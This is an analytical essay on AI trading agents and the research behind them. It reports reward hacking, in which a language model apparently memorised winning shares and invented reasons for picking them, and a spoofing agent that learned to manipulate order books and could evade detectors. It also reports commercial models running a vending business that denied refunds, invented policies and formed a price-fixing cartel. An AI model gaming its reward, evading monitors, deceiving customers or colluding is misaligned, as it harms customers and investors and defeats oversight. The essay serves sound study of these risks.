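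### Missing costs and prices from the future

TensorTrade's developers measured how commissions affect a trained agent. They trained PPO agents to trade bitcoin for dollars and compared their results on test data with buying and holding.

| Strategy | Profit on test data |
|---|---|
| Agent, no commission | +$239 |
| Agent, 0.1% commission | −$650 |
| Buy and hold | −$355 |

The developers conclude that the agent could predict the direction of the price but traded too often. If the agent made the same trades with and without commission, the difference of 889 dollars was the commission on about 889,000 dollars' worth of trades. TorchTrade's developers, who make a similar library, say that policies trained without fees typically overtrade.

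Such agents do what their simulator rewards, so the danger is that someone will believe the results. The survey *Agentic Trading* found that only 47 of 80 studies of language-model trading systems report explicit transaction costs. Some of the other 33 may have included costs without mentioning them, but a reader can't tell.

A simulator that replays old prices also leaves out the extra cost of large orders, which push the price against the trader. *A Review of Reinforcement Learning in Financial Applications* (2024) considers this omission reasonable in many applications, but it would be a serious mistake for an agent that chooses the size of its orders. Suppose the agent expects a gain of 0.3 per cent, and the simulator charges 0.1 per cent on orders of any size. An order of 10 million dollars then earns a simulated profit of 20,000 dollars. If the real cost is 0.1 per cent plus another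 0.1 per cent for every million dollars in the order, the same order loses 80,000 dollars. The most profitable order at that cost is 1 million dollars, which earns 1,000 dollars. Adding price impact to the simulator removes this error, but the agent may then learn to profit from moving prices, as *Can Reinforcement Learning Efficiently Discover Price Manipulation?* (2026) discusses.

A simulator can also reveal the future by accident. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets* (2026) warns that agents may learn to trade at prices that weren't available in real time. Market data usually come in bars, which summarise an hour or a day of trading by its opening, highest, lowest and closing prices. If the agent sees the whole bar and the simulator then fills its order at the opening price, the agent can buy only when the close is above the open and never lose. Saidd's simulator prevents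 this by leaving a gap between observing and trading.

The same paper warns about rescaling rewards with figures calculated from future data. Prices can leak the future in a simpler way. If a designer divides every price by the highest price in the whole data set, the agent sees the number 1 only at the peak and can learn to sell whenever it sees a 1. The designer may never notice, because the program contains no obvious error and the profits look like skill. These warnings describe what an agent could learn and don't identify one that did. But many studies leave open the possibility of a leak. *Agentic Trading* found that only 50 of the 80 studies report a chronological split between training and test data.

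*StoreBench* (2026), a simulator outside finance in which AI agents run an online shop, has a more thorough record. Its developers audited 756 trials and searched the code for exploits. One score, called continuity, was divided by the number of periods the agent had played, so an agent that quit after 5 of the 60 periods got a perfect 1.0. Although this flaw was easy to exploit, most agents with a perfect score hadn't done so, since 97 per cent of the trials got a perfect score but only 16 involved an agent that walked away.

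The audit also found that a rounding error made the payment system refuse full refunds but accept refunds that were too small. Someone who looked only at the completed refunds might have concluded that an honest agent was cheating its customers.

*StoreBench* has an automatic test for each exploit that runs whenever the developers change the code. Trading simulators could have similar tests. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* suggests checking whether a fixed, scripted policy can reproduce the impossible behaviour. If a script that buys whenever the current bar closes above its open makes a profit every time, the simulator is using a past price.

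### A language model trained on stock returns

Even an accurate simulator can't stop an agent from profiting from luck in the training data. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a language model, Qwen3-8B, to pick Chinese shares. Each input combined about 30,000 tokens (words or parts of words) of news, market data and interviews with one of 15 investment styles, such as looking for sustainable dividends. The model explained its reasoning and chose a portfolio.

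The profit-only reward was the portfolio's return over the next ten days, minus trading costs of 0.3 per cent and the return of the CSI 300 index of Chinese shares. The model generated eight answers to each input, and training made an answer more likely if its reward was above the average of the eight. Sun and colleagues trained the model on data from July 2024 to June 2025, then tested it on Chinese and American shares from July to October 2025.

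They also built a check on the model's reasoning. A search program first searches the input for passages about the chosen shares. A second language model, the judge, then scores from 0 to 1 how well the passages support the reasoning, how well the decision follows from the reasoning, and how well the decision fits the passages. The average of the three scores is the evidence score, $s$.

Sun and colleagues used this score in two rewards. With $r$ for the return, the first is

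$$r + 2s$$

and the second is

$$\begin{cases} r\,(0.5 + s) & \text{if } r > 0\\ r\,(2 - s) & \text{if } r \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Both rewards increase with better reasoning. The first adds the same bonus whatever the return, while in the second the benefit of good reasoning grows with the size of the gain or loss.

The table shows the average results, with the standard deviation across runs after the ± sign.

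| Reward in training | Return, China | Evidence score, China | Return, US | Evidence score, US |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 32.6 ± 2.6% | 0.90 | 16.9 ± 4.0% | 0.77 |
| Profit only | 37.6 ± 1.8% | 0.44 | 12.6 ± 1.2% | 0.66 |
| $r + 2s$ | 39.4 ± 1.2% | 0.96 | 11.4 ± 2.8% | 0.76 |
| Asymmetric reward | 37.8 ± 1.7% | 0.97 | 15.3 ± 4.3% | 0.78 |

Profit-only training raised the return on Chinese shares by 5 percentage points, but the evidence score fell by half and the hallucination rate rose from 0.02 to 0.23. Sun and colleagues call this reward hacking. They think the model memorised shares that had done well during training and then invented reasons for choosing them. The scores show that the model's explanations got worse, but the memorising is an inference, because the scores don't measure how it chose the shares.

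On American shares, all three kinds of training lowered the model's average return. The asymmetric reward lowered it least, by 1.6 points. These differences are uncertain. If each average comes from five runs, the gap between the untrained and profit-only models is a little over two standard errors, and the result for the asymmetric reward is not clearly different from either. The test also covered only four months, in which the main share indices rose by 17.9 per cent in China and 10.4 per cent in the US, so it does not show how the models would do in a falling market.

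The American results don't support the idea that better reasoning leads to better returns, either. The model trained on $r + 2s$ had a higher evidence score than the profit-only model but a lower return. DeepSeek-R1, a larger model that Sun and colleagues tested without further training, had the highest American return, 21.3 per cent, and the lowest evidence score, 0.47.

### When bad reasoning raises the reward

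Sun and colleagues also tried multiplying the return by the evidence score, but this encouraged the model to argue badly, because a low evidence score reduced the penalty for a loss. The table compares the rewards for a gain or loss of 4 percentage points, with an evidence score of 0.2 for weak reasoning and 0.9 for sound reasoning.

| Reward | Gain, weak | Gain, sound | Loss, weak | Loss, sound |
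|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 4.0 | 4.0 | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| $r \times s$ | 0.8 | 3.6 | −0.8 | −3.6 |
| $r + 2s$ | 4.4 | 5.8 | −3.6 | −2.2 |
| Asymmetric reward | 2.8 | 5.6 | −7.2 | −4.4 |

When the reward is $r \times s$, a low evidence score $s$ reduces the penalty for a loss. The model trained with this reward had an average evidence score of 0.711 on profitable trades and 0.578 on losing ones. With the asymmetric reward, the average score on losing trades was 0.966.

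Suppose all eight answers to one day's news lose about the same amount. The answers with the weakest reasoning get the highest rewards, and training makes them more likely. The model has to write its reasoning before the result of the trade is known, but if the news on those days has something in common, it can learn to reason badly whenever it recognises such a day.

This explanation of the observed drop in the score is an inference. Confusing news could also produce both weak reasoning and losing trades. The high score under the asymmetric reward counts against that, because the model was given the same news. Comparing the untrained model's scores on winning and losing trades would help settle the question.

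The asymmetric reward has a side effect of its own. When the evidence score is 1, it multiplies gains by 1.5 and losses by 1. Consider a trade that is equally likely to gain 4 or lose 5. It loses 0.5 on average, but its expected reward is

$$0.5 \times 1.5 \times 4 - 0.5 \times 5 = +0.5$$

To maximise its reward, the agent should therefore take this losing trade if it can argue for it well. The multipliers on gains and losses are equal only at a score of 0.75, and the trained model averaged 0.97 on Chinese shares, where the formula favours gains. Its maximum drawdown there was 12.0 per cent, compared with 10.9 for the profit-only model and 9.8 for the untrained one. The larger drawdown is consistent with that bias, but the model trained on $r + 2s$, which has no such bias, also had a drawdown of 12.0 per cent.

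Sun and colleagues argue that the asymmetric reward also reduces the effect of luck. A gain with an evidence score of zero is halved, which cuts the variance of the learning signal to a quarter. But their training method divides the rewards in each group by the group's standard deviation. If all eight answers in a group have gains and evidence scores of zero, halving every reward changes nothing. The method can discount a lucky gain only when another answer in the group has a different score.

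The result also depends heavily on the judge. When the judge read the full input instead of selected passages, the model trained with the asymmetric reward returned 26.5 per cent on Chinese shares, less than it did with no training. The evidence score is also a reward, so an agent could hack it by learning what the judge rates highly. Sun and colleagues stopped training at a preset point and acknowledge that longer training might teach the model to evade the check.

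### Is fitting noise a form of reward hacking?

Most machine learning researchers would say a model is overfitting when it learns chance patterns in its training data. TorchTrade's developers apply the term "overfitting" to agents that trade profitably on training data but do worse on new data. Sun and colleagues call much the same thing reward hacking.

Some definitions of reward hacking are broad enough to include memorising which shares happened to do well in the training data. *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) lists six kinds of reward hacking, including exploiting bugs in the environment and pursuing a measure that correlates poorly with the true objective. One of the paper's detectors checks for a falling correlation between the training reward and the true objective. If the true objective is future profit, that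 detector could flag memorisation as well as a badly written reward. None of the 15 test environments involves trading, so Shihab and colleagues didn't have to distinguish the two.

Skalse and colleagues define reward hacking by comparing two reward functions. If the investor wants profit and the reward is profit, the two functions are the same, so reward hacking cannot occur under this definition. One could instead treat the average return on the training days as the proxy and the expected future return as the true reward. Memorising which shares happened to do well in training would then count as reward hacking, but so would nearly all overfitting, and the term would be much less useful. "Model exploitation" describes the problem better, since the reward stays the same while policies rank differently in the replayed market and the real one.

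The distinction matters because more data makes memorising less rewarding, but no amount of data fixes the reward $r \times s$, in which weak reasoning shrinks every loss. Suppose 1,000 shares all have the same expected return as the index, and each share's yearly return differs from it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 40 percentage points. After one year, the luckiest share will be about 130 points ahead of the index, and an agent that memorises its name will earn a very high reward in training. Over ten years, the luckiest share's average lead shrinks to about 41 points a year.

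Testing an agent on new data from the same market usually shows whether it overfitted or hacked the reward. The reward will fall if the agent overfitted, but it can stay high after reward hacking while something else the investor wants gets worse. The profit-only model in *Trade-R1* doesn't look overfitted to the Chinese training period, because it earned more than the untrained model over the next four months. That would have satisfied an investor who wanted only profit from Chinese shares. An investor who read the model's explanations before deciding whether to trust a trade would have been worse off, so it is fair to call this reward hacking in that investor's case. If the lower return on American shares is more than chance, it looks more like overfitting to one market.

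## Do agents rewarded for profit learn to manipulate or collude?

An agent can also earn real profit in ways that the law or the investor forbids. Researchers have concentrated on spoofing and collusion. A spoofer misleads other traders by placing orders it intends to cancel before anyone fills them. Colluding traders compete less so they can share the profit a monopolist would make.

### An agent that learned to spoof

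Many traders study the order book, the list of orders waiting to trade, for signs of where the price is going. A large buy order suggests demand, even if it is a spoof, an order the trader plans to cancel before it trades. *Learning Unfair Trading* (Martínez-Miranda, McBurney and Howard, 2015) examines whether an agent that maximises the growth of a portfolio would manipulate the market in this way. The agent moves around a small grid of growth levels and can trade honestly or manipulatively. In a simulation based on 1995 share prices, the manipulative strategy performed best. But the model assumes the effect of manipulation, and no simulated trader reacts to the orders. It therefore shows what an agent would do if spoofing were profitable, but doesn't test whether it is.

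In *Learning Not to Spoof*, Byrd (2022) built a market in which the other traders react. It had 500 traders who quoted random prices around a private estimate of the share's value, 500 who traded when the price differed from their estimate, and ten fast traders who predicted short-term price moves from the order book. Byrd added a Q-learning agent that could buy, sell, place orders below the market price and cancel them. Its reward was realised profit minus a small charge for each message to the exchange.

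To find out whether the agent spoofed, Byrd trained a neural network to detect spoofing. He wrote a program that spoofs, ran it in the market, and cut every trader's activity into sequences of 20 actions. The network learned to score each sequence from 0 to 1, where 1 means spoofing. It made 37 errors on about 522,000 sequences held out of training.

The table shows average results per simulated day, in dollars. The last column excludes the fastest of the ten order-book traders because Byrd reports it separately.

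| Agent | Detector score | Agent's profit | Result per order-book trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed honest rule | 0.000 | 517 | −1,654 |
| Fixed spoofing rule | 0.842 | 48,627 | −158,853 |
| Learned, unable to cancel orders | 0.000 | 405 | −1,776 |
| Learned, profit only | 0.755 | 61,764 | −756,587 |
| Learned, detector reduces the reward | 0.072 | 19,987 | −86,130 |
| Learned, detector adjusts the choices | 0.043 | 21,871 | −83,964 |

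The profit-only agent learned to spoof without any encouragement. Its profit depended on the size of the orders it could place, and at four of the six sizes Byrd tried, it earned more than both of his hand-written spoofing strategies. The score of 0.755 is an average over all six sizes, while the profit in the table is for the largest. Honest trading was also profitable, since an agent that couldn't cancel orders made money on 95 per cent of days, but spoofing made about 150 times as much.

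The agent's profit reflects only a small part of the harm. If the published figures are averages per trader, gains and losses across the market add up to almost zero, as they should. On that reading, the ten order-book traders together lost about 7 million dollars a day. The agent collected less than 1 per cent of that, and the rest went to the thousand other traders.

It is less clear whether the agent broke the law. The American definition of spoofing requires intent to cancel an order, and Byrd notes that the futures regulator does not treat reckless trading as spoofing. An agent that discovers the strategy by accident may therefore not violate the current rule. A firm that had seen the detector scores and used the agent anyway would presumably have a weaker defence.

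### Penalties based on a detector

Byrd tried two ways of using the detector to discourage spoofing. The first reduces the reward for closing a profitable position:

$$r' = r\,(1 - \Theta)$$

where $r$ is the original reward and $\Theta$ is the detector's score for the agent's last 20 actions. A gain of 1,000 dollars with a score of 0.9 counts as only 100. Losses still count in full, so the agent can't shrink a loss by spoofing.

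The second method leaves the reward unchanged and alters how the agent chooses. Before each action, the program calculates the score $\Theta$ that each possible action would produce and multiplies the action's estimated value by $1 - \Theta$. This makes a suspicious action less likely if its estimated value is positive, but more likely if it is negative. For example, a score of 0.9 changes an estimate of −2 to −0.2.

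Both methods cut the average score by at least 90 per cent and the profit by about two thirds. They also eliminated the profit-only agent's rare but catastrophic losses. Byrd thinks these losses occurred when other traders filled orders that the agent had meant to cancel.

By a rough calculation, the first method would count the profit-only agent's 61,764 dollars as about 15,100 at a score of 0.755. It counts the guided agent's profit as about 18,500 and the honest rule's as 517. The discount was large enough to move the agent away from blatant spoofing, but honest trading still earned far less reward.

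Byrd concludes that the guided agents made high profits without learning to spoof, but I am less sure. They earned about 40 times as much as the honest rule, and the order-book traders lost about 50 times as much as they did alongside that rule. One possible explanation is that the guided agents still spoofed occasionally, since an agent that spoofs blatantly in one sequence out of 23 and never otherwise would have an average score of about 0.043. They may also have misled other traders in ways the detector missed. It considers only the type and direction of each order, and all its examples of spoofing came from one family of strategies.

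When a penalty depends on a detector's score, an agent can reduce it just as well by evading the detector as by trading honestly. Byrd acknowledges that his methods can inhibit only what the detector recognises, and cites a study by Xintong Wang and Michael Wellman in which a spoofing agent learned to disguise its activity as market making. He recommends using several detectors at once. A designer could also keep one detector out of training and use it only for the final test, or check how much other traders lose when the agent is present. Preventing the agent from cancelling orders gives it nothing to evade, but in Byrd's market this also removed most of the profit.

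### What traders gain by holding back

Collusion requires at least two agents. Suppose two traders know that a share is worth 12 dollars more than its usual price, and each share they buy raises the price by 1 cent. Both pay the price that results from their combined orders.

| A buys | B buys | Price rise | A's profit | B's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 400 | $8.00 | $1,600 | $1,600 |
| 300 | 300 | $6.00 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
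| 450 | 300 | $7.50 | $2,025 | $1,350 |

In the first row, neither trader can gain by changing their order alone, which economists call a Nash equilibrium. In the second row, the traders form a cartel, and both buy less and earn more. But A can earn another 225 dollars by cheating, as in the third row. If B responds by going back to 400 shares for a while, and A does too, A earns 200 dollars less per round than in the cartel. Two such rounds cost A more than it gained by cheating, so the threat of punishment can keep both traders at 300 shares.

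Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2025), in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency*, put Q-learning agents in a repeated market of this kind. The market also includes noise traders, who place random orders, and investors who ignore news about the asset's value. Each agent knows the asset's current value and the previous round's price and value. Its payoff is its own profit, and it can't communicate with the other agent. The agents learned to hold back their trading under a wide range of conditions, and they earned more than they would have by competing. Other investors suffered because the market became less liquid and prices revealed less about value. In the example, the cartel's price rises by only 6 dollars when the share is worth 12 dollars more.

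Dou and colleagues found that agents reach this result in two ways. One is a price-trigger strategy, which agents learn when there is little noise and many investors ignore news. They hold back while the price stays near its expected level and trade aggressively after it moves far away. Noise has to be low because the agents can detect cheating only from the price.

In noisier markets, the agents keep their orders small without punishing each other. The cause is a flaw in learning that Dou and colleagues call over-pruning bias. Suppose an order for 450 shares is better than one for 300, but a run of bad luck makes the agent estimate that it is worse. The agent stops placing the larger order, so it never corrects the estimate. If good luck makes the estimate too high, the agent keeps placing the order and the estimate comes back down. Only underestimates last, and they are more common for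 large orders, whose results vary more. If random orders move the price by $3, the profit on 450 shares changes by $1,350, compared with $900 for 300 shares.

More noise in the market weakens the price-trigger strategy but strengthens the bias. Caring more about future profit makes agents collude more when they rely on punishment, but makes little difference when their collusion comes from the bias. A chart of profits against noise in *AI Trading in Financial Markets* (Goldstein, 2026) shows collusive results at low and high noise but not in between.

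### Do the agents punish cheating?

High profits alone can't show which mechanism produced them, so Tran and Yu (2026) tested for punishment directly in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cheat for one round, and compared its rival's behaviour in the two versions. Both versions used the same random numbers, so any difference came from the cheating.

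They first checked the test on agents that set prices for competing products, where earlier studies had found punishment. When one Q-learning agent cut its price, its rival responded with a cut 1.3 times as large, and the agent that cheated lost money. Q-learning traders were 86 per cent of the way from competition to a perfect cartel, but when one cheated, its rival did not respond, and the cheat's profit rose by 23 per cent of one round's competitive profit.

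Two further results suggest that over-pruning bias was the cause. Agents that counted only the current round's profit, and so had no reason to avoid later punishment, traded even more cautiously. The bias disappeared when Tran and Yu let the agents update their estimates for orders they hadn't placed.

With a tenth of the noise, the rival did respond, but too weakly to make cheating unprofitable. This seems to conflict with the price-trigger strategies that Dou and colleagues found at low noise. The difference may be because the market Tran and Yu describe has no investors who ignore news. Dou and colleagues proved that price-trigger collusion can't be sustained if such investors have too little influence on prices.

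Tran and Yu also used reinforcement learning to train small language models to trade against copies of themselves. One model earned 1.15 times the competitive profit, about as much as a perfect cartel would. But it had only learned to order a number of units equal to the asset value stated in its prompt. It did the same when it traded alone, and did not respond to cheating at all.

*Beyond Supra-Competitive Outcomes* (Koulouris and Campajola, 2026) reports much stronger evidence of punishment in a different trading task. Two agents trained with PPO each had to sell 100 units of an asset in ten steps. Selling quickly lowers the price for both, so they do better if both sell gradually. In all ten pairs, both agents had lower costs than in the Nash equilibrium. The researchers then forced one agent to make a first trade that would have been profitable if its rival had not reacted. The rival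 sold faster over the next few steps, and in all 10,000 test cases the agent that deviated lost more than it had gained.

Selling faster isn't necessarily punishment, since a seller might rationally speed up when the price starts to fall. But Koulouris and Campajola found other selling schedules that would have earned the rival more and hurt the cheat less, which suggests that the rival wasn't only maximising its profit in that episode. The result covers one kind of cheating in a market with almost no noise, where an agent can infer its rival's trades from the price. That inference would be harder in real markets, where prices move for many other reasons.

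### Why the mechanism matters

Aaron Brown objects to the word "collusion". In *Wharton's Collusion Paper Is Just How Markets Work* (2025), he asks how there can be secret agreements without agreements, or wrongdoing without intent. Intent also matters in American antitrust law, where proving a violation often requires some evidence of intentional coordination, according to *The Illusion of Collusion* (2024).

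Many economists define collusion by how competitors would respond to cheating, so it can exist without communication. By this definition, the agents that Koulouris and Campajola tested were colluding, because each one's behaviour made cheating unprofitable for the other. The biased traders were not colluding, because either could have earned more by trading aggressively at any time, but neither had learned this. Brown's objection therefore seems right for the biased agents and less convincing for the ones that punish cheating.

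Biased agents also fail by the standard of a profit-only reward, because they earn less than they could. Dou and colleagues doubt that competition would remove the bias, even though an investor who fixed it in one agent would earn more at first and give the other agent's owner a reason to do the same. When they let agents choose how accurately to learn, the agents tended to settle on less advanced methods, although either could have gained by switching alone.

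The right remedy also depends on the mechanism. Koulouris and Campajola cite a method by Karthik Sivachandran and Rohan Paleja that penalizes retaliation during training and reduced collusion in pricing experiments. Such a penalty would have no effect on biased traders, because they don't retaliate; they need better learning instead. *The Illusion of Collusion* studies simple algorithms that learn without punishing anyone, and finds that collusive results always emerge when two identical algorithms choose deterministically, but never last when both use certain methods that keep experimenting at random. *Artificial Intelligence and Spontaneous Collusion* (2022) traces some collusion to algorithms that are slow to discover how profitable competing would be.

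Goldstein stresses that the harm to other investors is similar in both cases. He suggests that regulators may need to stop relying on proof of communication or intent when the traders are algorithms. If they do, they could use a test like Tran and Yu's to decide whether to look for retaliation or faulty learning.

### Planning agents and trend followers

The Q-learning agents described so far only react to past results. Dou, Goldstein and Ji also studied agents that plan by anticipating how their current trades will affect later market conditions. Their working paper, *Financial Market Fragility in the Era of AI Planning*, adds investors who buy after prices rise and sell after they fall. In its model, other traders who could correct the price have limited means to do so.

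According to Goldstein, after good news about an asset, the planning agents bought together and pushed the price above the asset's true value, then sold together, and the price fell back. The agents profited at the trend followers' expense. They did this without communicating, and agents that only reacted to past results did not behave this way. Knowledge at Wharton's *How AI Planning Could Create Financial Market Fragility* (2026) describes the planning agents' conduct as manipulation.

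The agent needs the trend followers to profit from pushing the price up. Without them, it gains nothing by buying and then selling the same amount, because its purchases raise the price it pays and its sales lower the price it receives. Followers buy at the higher price and give the agent someone to sell to. This kind of manipulation could also do more damage than collusion, because it makes prices more volatile and leads to sudden reversals, whereas agents that collude trade less than they otherwise would.

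### Would this work in a real market?

Critics can reply that simulated markets are too easy to move. In Byrd's market, the order-book traders keep reacting to misleading orders no matter how much they lose, while real traders would change their methods or stop trading. The same applies to trend followers who never learn that the price will reverse. The agents' profits are therefore poor evidence of what they could earn in real markets.

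Traders in the simulations tolerate manipulation for longer than real traders would, but the incentive to manipulate exists in real markets too. Byrd cites evidence of widespread spoofing on the Korea Exchange and reports that the American futures regulator filed and resolved 16 spoofing cases in 2020, including one with a record $920 million settlement.

Goldstein argues that people may behave differently outside the laboratory, but that experiments on algorithms largely avoid this worry because an algorithm doesn't react to being in an experiment. The learning rule does stay the same, but what the agent learns depends on the market it trains in. If the real market has more noise, more competitors or different rules, the same algorithm may learn something else.

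Training time is another obstacle. The agents Dou and colleagues studied needed 20 million to 50 billion rounds to settle on a strategy. At one round per second during American trading hours, that would take about three to 8,500 years. A firm would have to train such an agent mostly against simulated rivals, and what the agent learned might not work against a competitor's real one.

Dou and colleagues also gave all the agents in their main experiments the same algorithm and settings. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026), two copies of a language model that set product prices took about 195 rounds on average to reach sustained collusion. When one copy faced a Q-learning agent instead, the pair never reached it. This result is reassuring only if trading firms use different systems. *Evolution of Market Microstructure in the Age of AI* (2026) warns that agents trained on similar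 data, or running the same model, may share their errors.

### A vending machine told to maximise profit

Agents can also engage in misconduct when their profit goal comes from a written instruction instead of a training reward. Eugene Soltes and Harper Jung of Harvard Business School, working with the company Andon Labs, asked 20 commercial AI models to run a simulated vending-machine business for a year and maximise its profit (Harvard Gazette, *Single-minded pursuit of profit can get firms in trouble*). Each agent started with 500 dollars and a few snacks and drinks, and had to find suppliers, set prices and answer customers. The researchers did not tell the agents to break rules or to follow them.

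The agents denied refunds by claiming that defects were normal, invented company policies to avoid accepting returns, and agreed on prices with competitors. In some runs, four agents shared a market and could email each other. Three of them formed a cartel that they named the Bay Street Triumvirate. One member then discovered that another was undercutting the agreed price and called this a "declaration of war", and the cartel broke up.

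The simulation charged agents 2 dollars a day plus a fee for the text they processed, to make the business realistic. This also affected their conduct, because thinking about a complaint cost money. Their logs show that they moved from weighing each refund request to dismissing most of them, often without reading them properly. Dismissing a request can save an agent money even when the customer deserves a refund, unless the simulation makes the lost goodwill expensive enough.

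Soltes calls the misconduct deliberate, based on the agents' actions and their written reasoning. The reasoning is weaker evidence than the actions. A refused refund harms the customer whatever the agent's reasoning was, but models don't always act on what they write. Tran and Yu found that language models setting prices often wrote about price wars or retaliation, but only one of the models they tested without special instructions or training retaliated.

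Some of this misconduct is easier in a shop than in a financial market. The vending-machine agents could negotiate openly with rivals they knew by name, while traders on an exchange usually see only anonymous orders. With four sellers, each agent could set its own prices and easily notice when another undercut it, whereas a small trader has to accept the market price and can't tell who moved it. Most trading agents also have no customers to deceive about refunds. The experiment is therefore weak evidence of whether the same models would manipulate share prices, but it shows that some will break ordinary business rules that aren't in their profit instructions. No agent was told to obey the law, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the misconduct adding that instruction would have prevented.

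## Do language models told to make money take reckless risks?

Many trading agents today were never trained with trading profit as a reward. Their owners take a general-purpose language model, write the goal into its prompt (the text it receives before each decision), and connect it to a trading account. The vending-machine agents that refused refunds and fixed prices were also given their profit goal only in a prompt.

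### How an instruction differs from a reward

A reward changes an agent's weights, the numbers in its neural network that determine what it does. Sun and colleagues used one to train a language model on stock returns. Telling a model to "maximise profit" only adds text to its prompt, alongside the prices. Its weights stay the same, so a loss affects its later decisions only if a later prompt mentions it.

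A language model that is told to make money, but not trained on its trading results, can't learn through thousands of episodes of trial and error that a simulator cancels debts. But it still has habits from its earlier training, which included text by gamblers as well as financial advisers, and trading losses don't correct those habits.

An instruction is also less precise than a reward. For the even-money bet that wins 55 per cent of the time, a plain profit reward favours staking everything and a log reward favours staking 10 per cent. A model told to make as much money as possible might do either, or decline to gamble at all.

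### A preference for well-known companies

Jake Nesler, a software engineer in Pennsylvania, spent two and a half weeks teaching Anthropic's model Claude how he thought about risk, then gave it 100,000 dollars of simulated money. The agent kept choosing large, steady companies, and Nesler had to push it repeatedly towards riskier trades, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI day traders seemed like the future. Then the losses started* (May 2026). Other traders also struggled with this caution. After Nesler's adjustments, the agent returned about 7 per cent in 30 days, compared with 4.5 per cent for the S&P 500, but its drawdowns reached 22 per cent.

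The article attributes the models' caution to their training on large amounts of financial advice. That is plausible but untested, and other evidence suggests that models do take risks. A working paper distributed by the National Bureau of Economic Research, which the Hindustan Times described in September 2026, summarised its findings as "AI takes risk". The AI models recommended concentrated portfolios, highly valued shares and the companies with the most media coverage.

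The two accounts may describe the same behavior. A portfolio of a few famous companies seems cautious compared with trading options, but it is risky compared with an index fund. If so, the models prefer familiar companies rather than low risk.

### Betting on a losing slot machine

Controlled experiments can separate the goal from the freedom to choose a stake. Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six language models 100 dollars each to play a simulated slot machine. A bet won 30 per cent of the time and paid three times the stake, so each dollar staked lost 10 cents on average:

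$$0.3 \times 3 - 1 = -0.10$$

The most profitable policy was to stop immediately. Under one betting rule every bet was 10 dollars, and under the other the model chose a stake between 5 and 100 dollars. Lee and colleagues also varied the prompt by adding or leaving out five passages, including one that asked the model to maximise its reward and another that asked it to set its own target. Each model played 1,600 games under each betting rule.

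In a second experiment, the models played an investment game in which they could exit or take one of three gambles, each of which lost money on average. The table shows how often each model went bankrupt.

| Model | Slot machine, fixed stake | Slot machine, free stake | Investment game, no target | Investment game, own target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.0% | 21.3% | 16.1% | 49.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.0% | 6.3% | 5.9% | 33.2% |
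| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | 51.4% | 67.6% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 0.0% | 20.5% | 21.4% | 42.4% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | 7.0% | 10.8% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0% | 5.4% | 10.6% | 10.9% |

Every model went bankrupt more often when it could choose its stake. This is partly because a player with 100 dollars who bets 10 at a time needs at least ten rounds to lose it all, and most models stopped well before that.

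In the investment game, asking models to set a target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19 to 36 per cent. It also made them choose the riskiest gamble more often, even though that gamble lost at least as much on average as the safest one. Asking models to maximise their reward made no clear difference to bankruptcies in this game but raised them on the slot machine.

A target can encourage larger bets after a loss. Suppose a model has 66 dollars and a target of 100. On the slot machine, a winning bet gains twice the stake, so a winning 17-dollar bet would reach the target. If the model loses that bet, it has 49 dollars and needs to stake 25.50 to reach the target with one win, which raises the share of its balance at stake from 26 to 52 per cent. If it loses again, it has 23.50, and no single win can reach the target. A fixed penalty for finishing below the starting sum has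 a similar effect on a trained agent.

The models didn't always stop when they reached their targets. With the target-setting prompt, they raised the target during play in 25 to 37 per cent of games, counting only targets they stated outright.

### Choosing again after a loss

Lee and colleagues tested whether free betting was dangerous only because it allowed bigger bets. They gave three of the models the same maximum bet in both versions. The models had to bet the maximum or stop in the fixed version, but could bet any amount up to it in the free version. With a maximum of 70 dollars, the bankruptcy rate was still 45 percentage points higher in the free version.

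The models that could choose their stakes bet less per round but kept playing. When GPT-4o-mini had to bet 70 dollars, it played in only 36 per cent of games and never bet again after a first loss. When it could choose its stake, it played every game, bet about 21 dollars on average, always bet again after a first loss, and went bankrupt in 40 per cent of games.

Another experiment gave LLaMA-3.1-8B one extra freedom at a time, with 100 or 200 games for each rule.

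| Betting rule | Bankruptcies |
|---|---|
| 70 dollars every round | 2% |
| Model chooses a stake once, up to 70 dollars | 5% |
| Model chooses every round, up to 70 dollars | 85% |
| Model chooses every round, up to its whole balance | 80% |

Letting the model choose its stake once caused almost no increase in bankruptcies, and raising the maximum stake from 70 dollars to the whole balance caused no further increase. Bankruptcies jumped when the model could choose a new stake after each result. The same change raised Gemma-2-9B's bankruptcy rate from 1 to only 15 per cent, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

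The prompt also affects how often models go bankrupt. Without the five extra passages, two of the three models in the equal-maximum test never went bankrupt under either betting rule. In the main slot-machine experiment, the bankruptcy rate among four models free to choose their stakes rose from 11.5 per cent with no extra passages to 59 per cent with all five. Two of those passages stated the odds and the payout, and models given both still went bankrupt often. But an instruction to maximise expected value narrowed the gap between free and fixed betting wherever there was one.

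Lee and colleagues also compared the internal activity of LLaMA and Gemma before bold bets with their activity before cautious ones, then added the difference to the models' activity in new games. Both models bet a larger share of their balance. This suggests that the tendency to bet boldly is partly a property of the model, though a prompt can strengthen or weaken it.

These models are small or old by late-2026 standards, and a prompt that describes a casino may lead a model to imitate a gambler. The investment game avoids the casino setting, but its money is also imaginary.

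### Real money in Alpha Arena

The best-known test with real money is Alpha Arena, a contest run by the company Nof1. From 18 October to 3 November 2025, six models each used 10,000 dollars to trade perpetual futures on six cryptocurrencies. Nof1's *Exploring the Limits of Large Language Models as Quant Traders* describes the set-up. Every two or three minutes, each model received prices and the state of its account, but no news and no record of its earlier decisions. Its one stated goal was to maximise profit, and it chose its own position size and leverage. Each prompt also included the account's Sharpe ratio, to discourage reckless trading.

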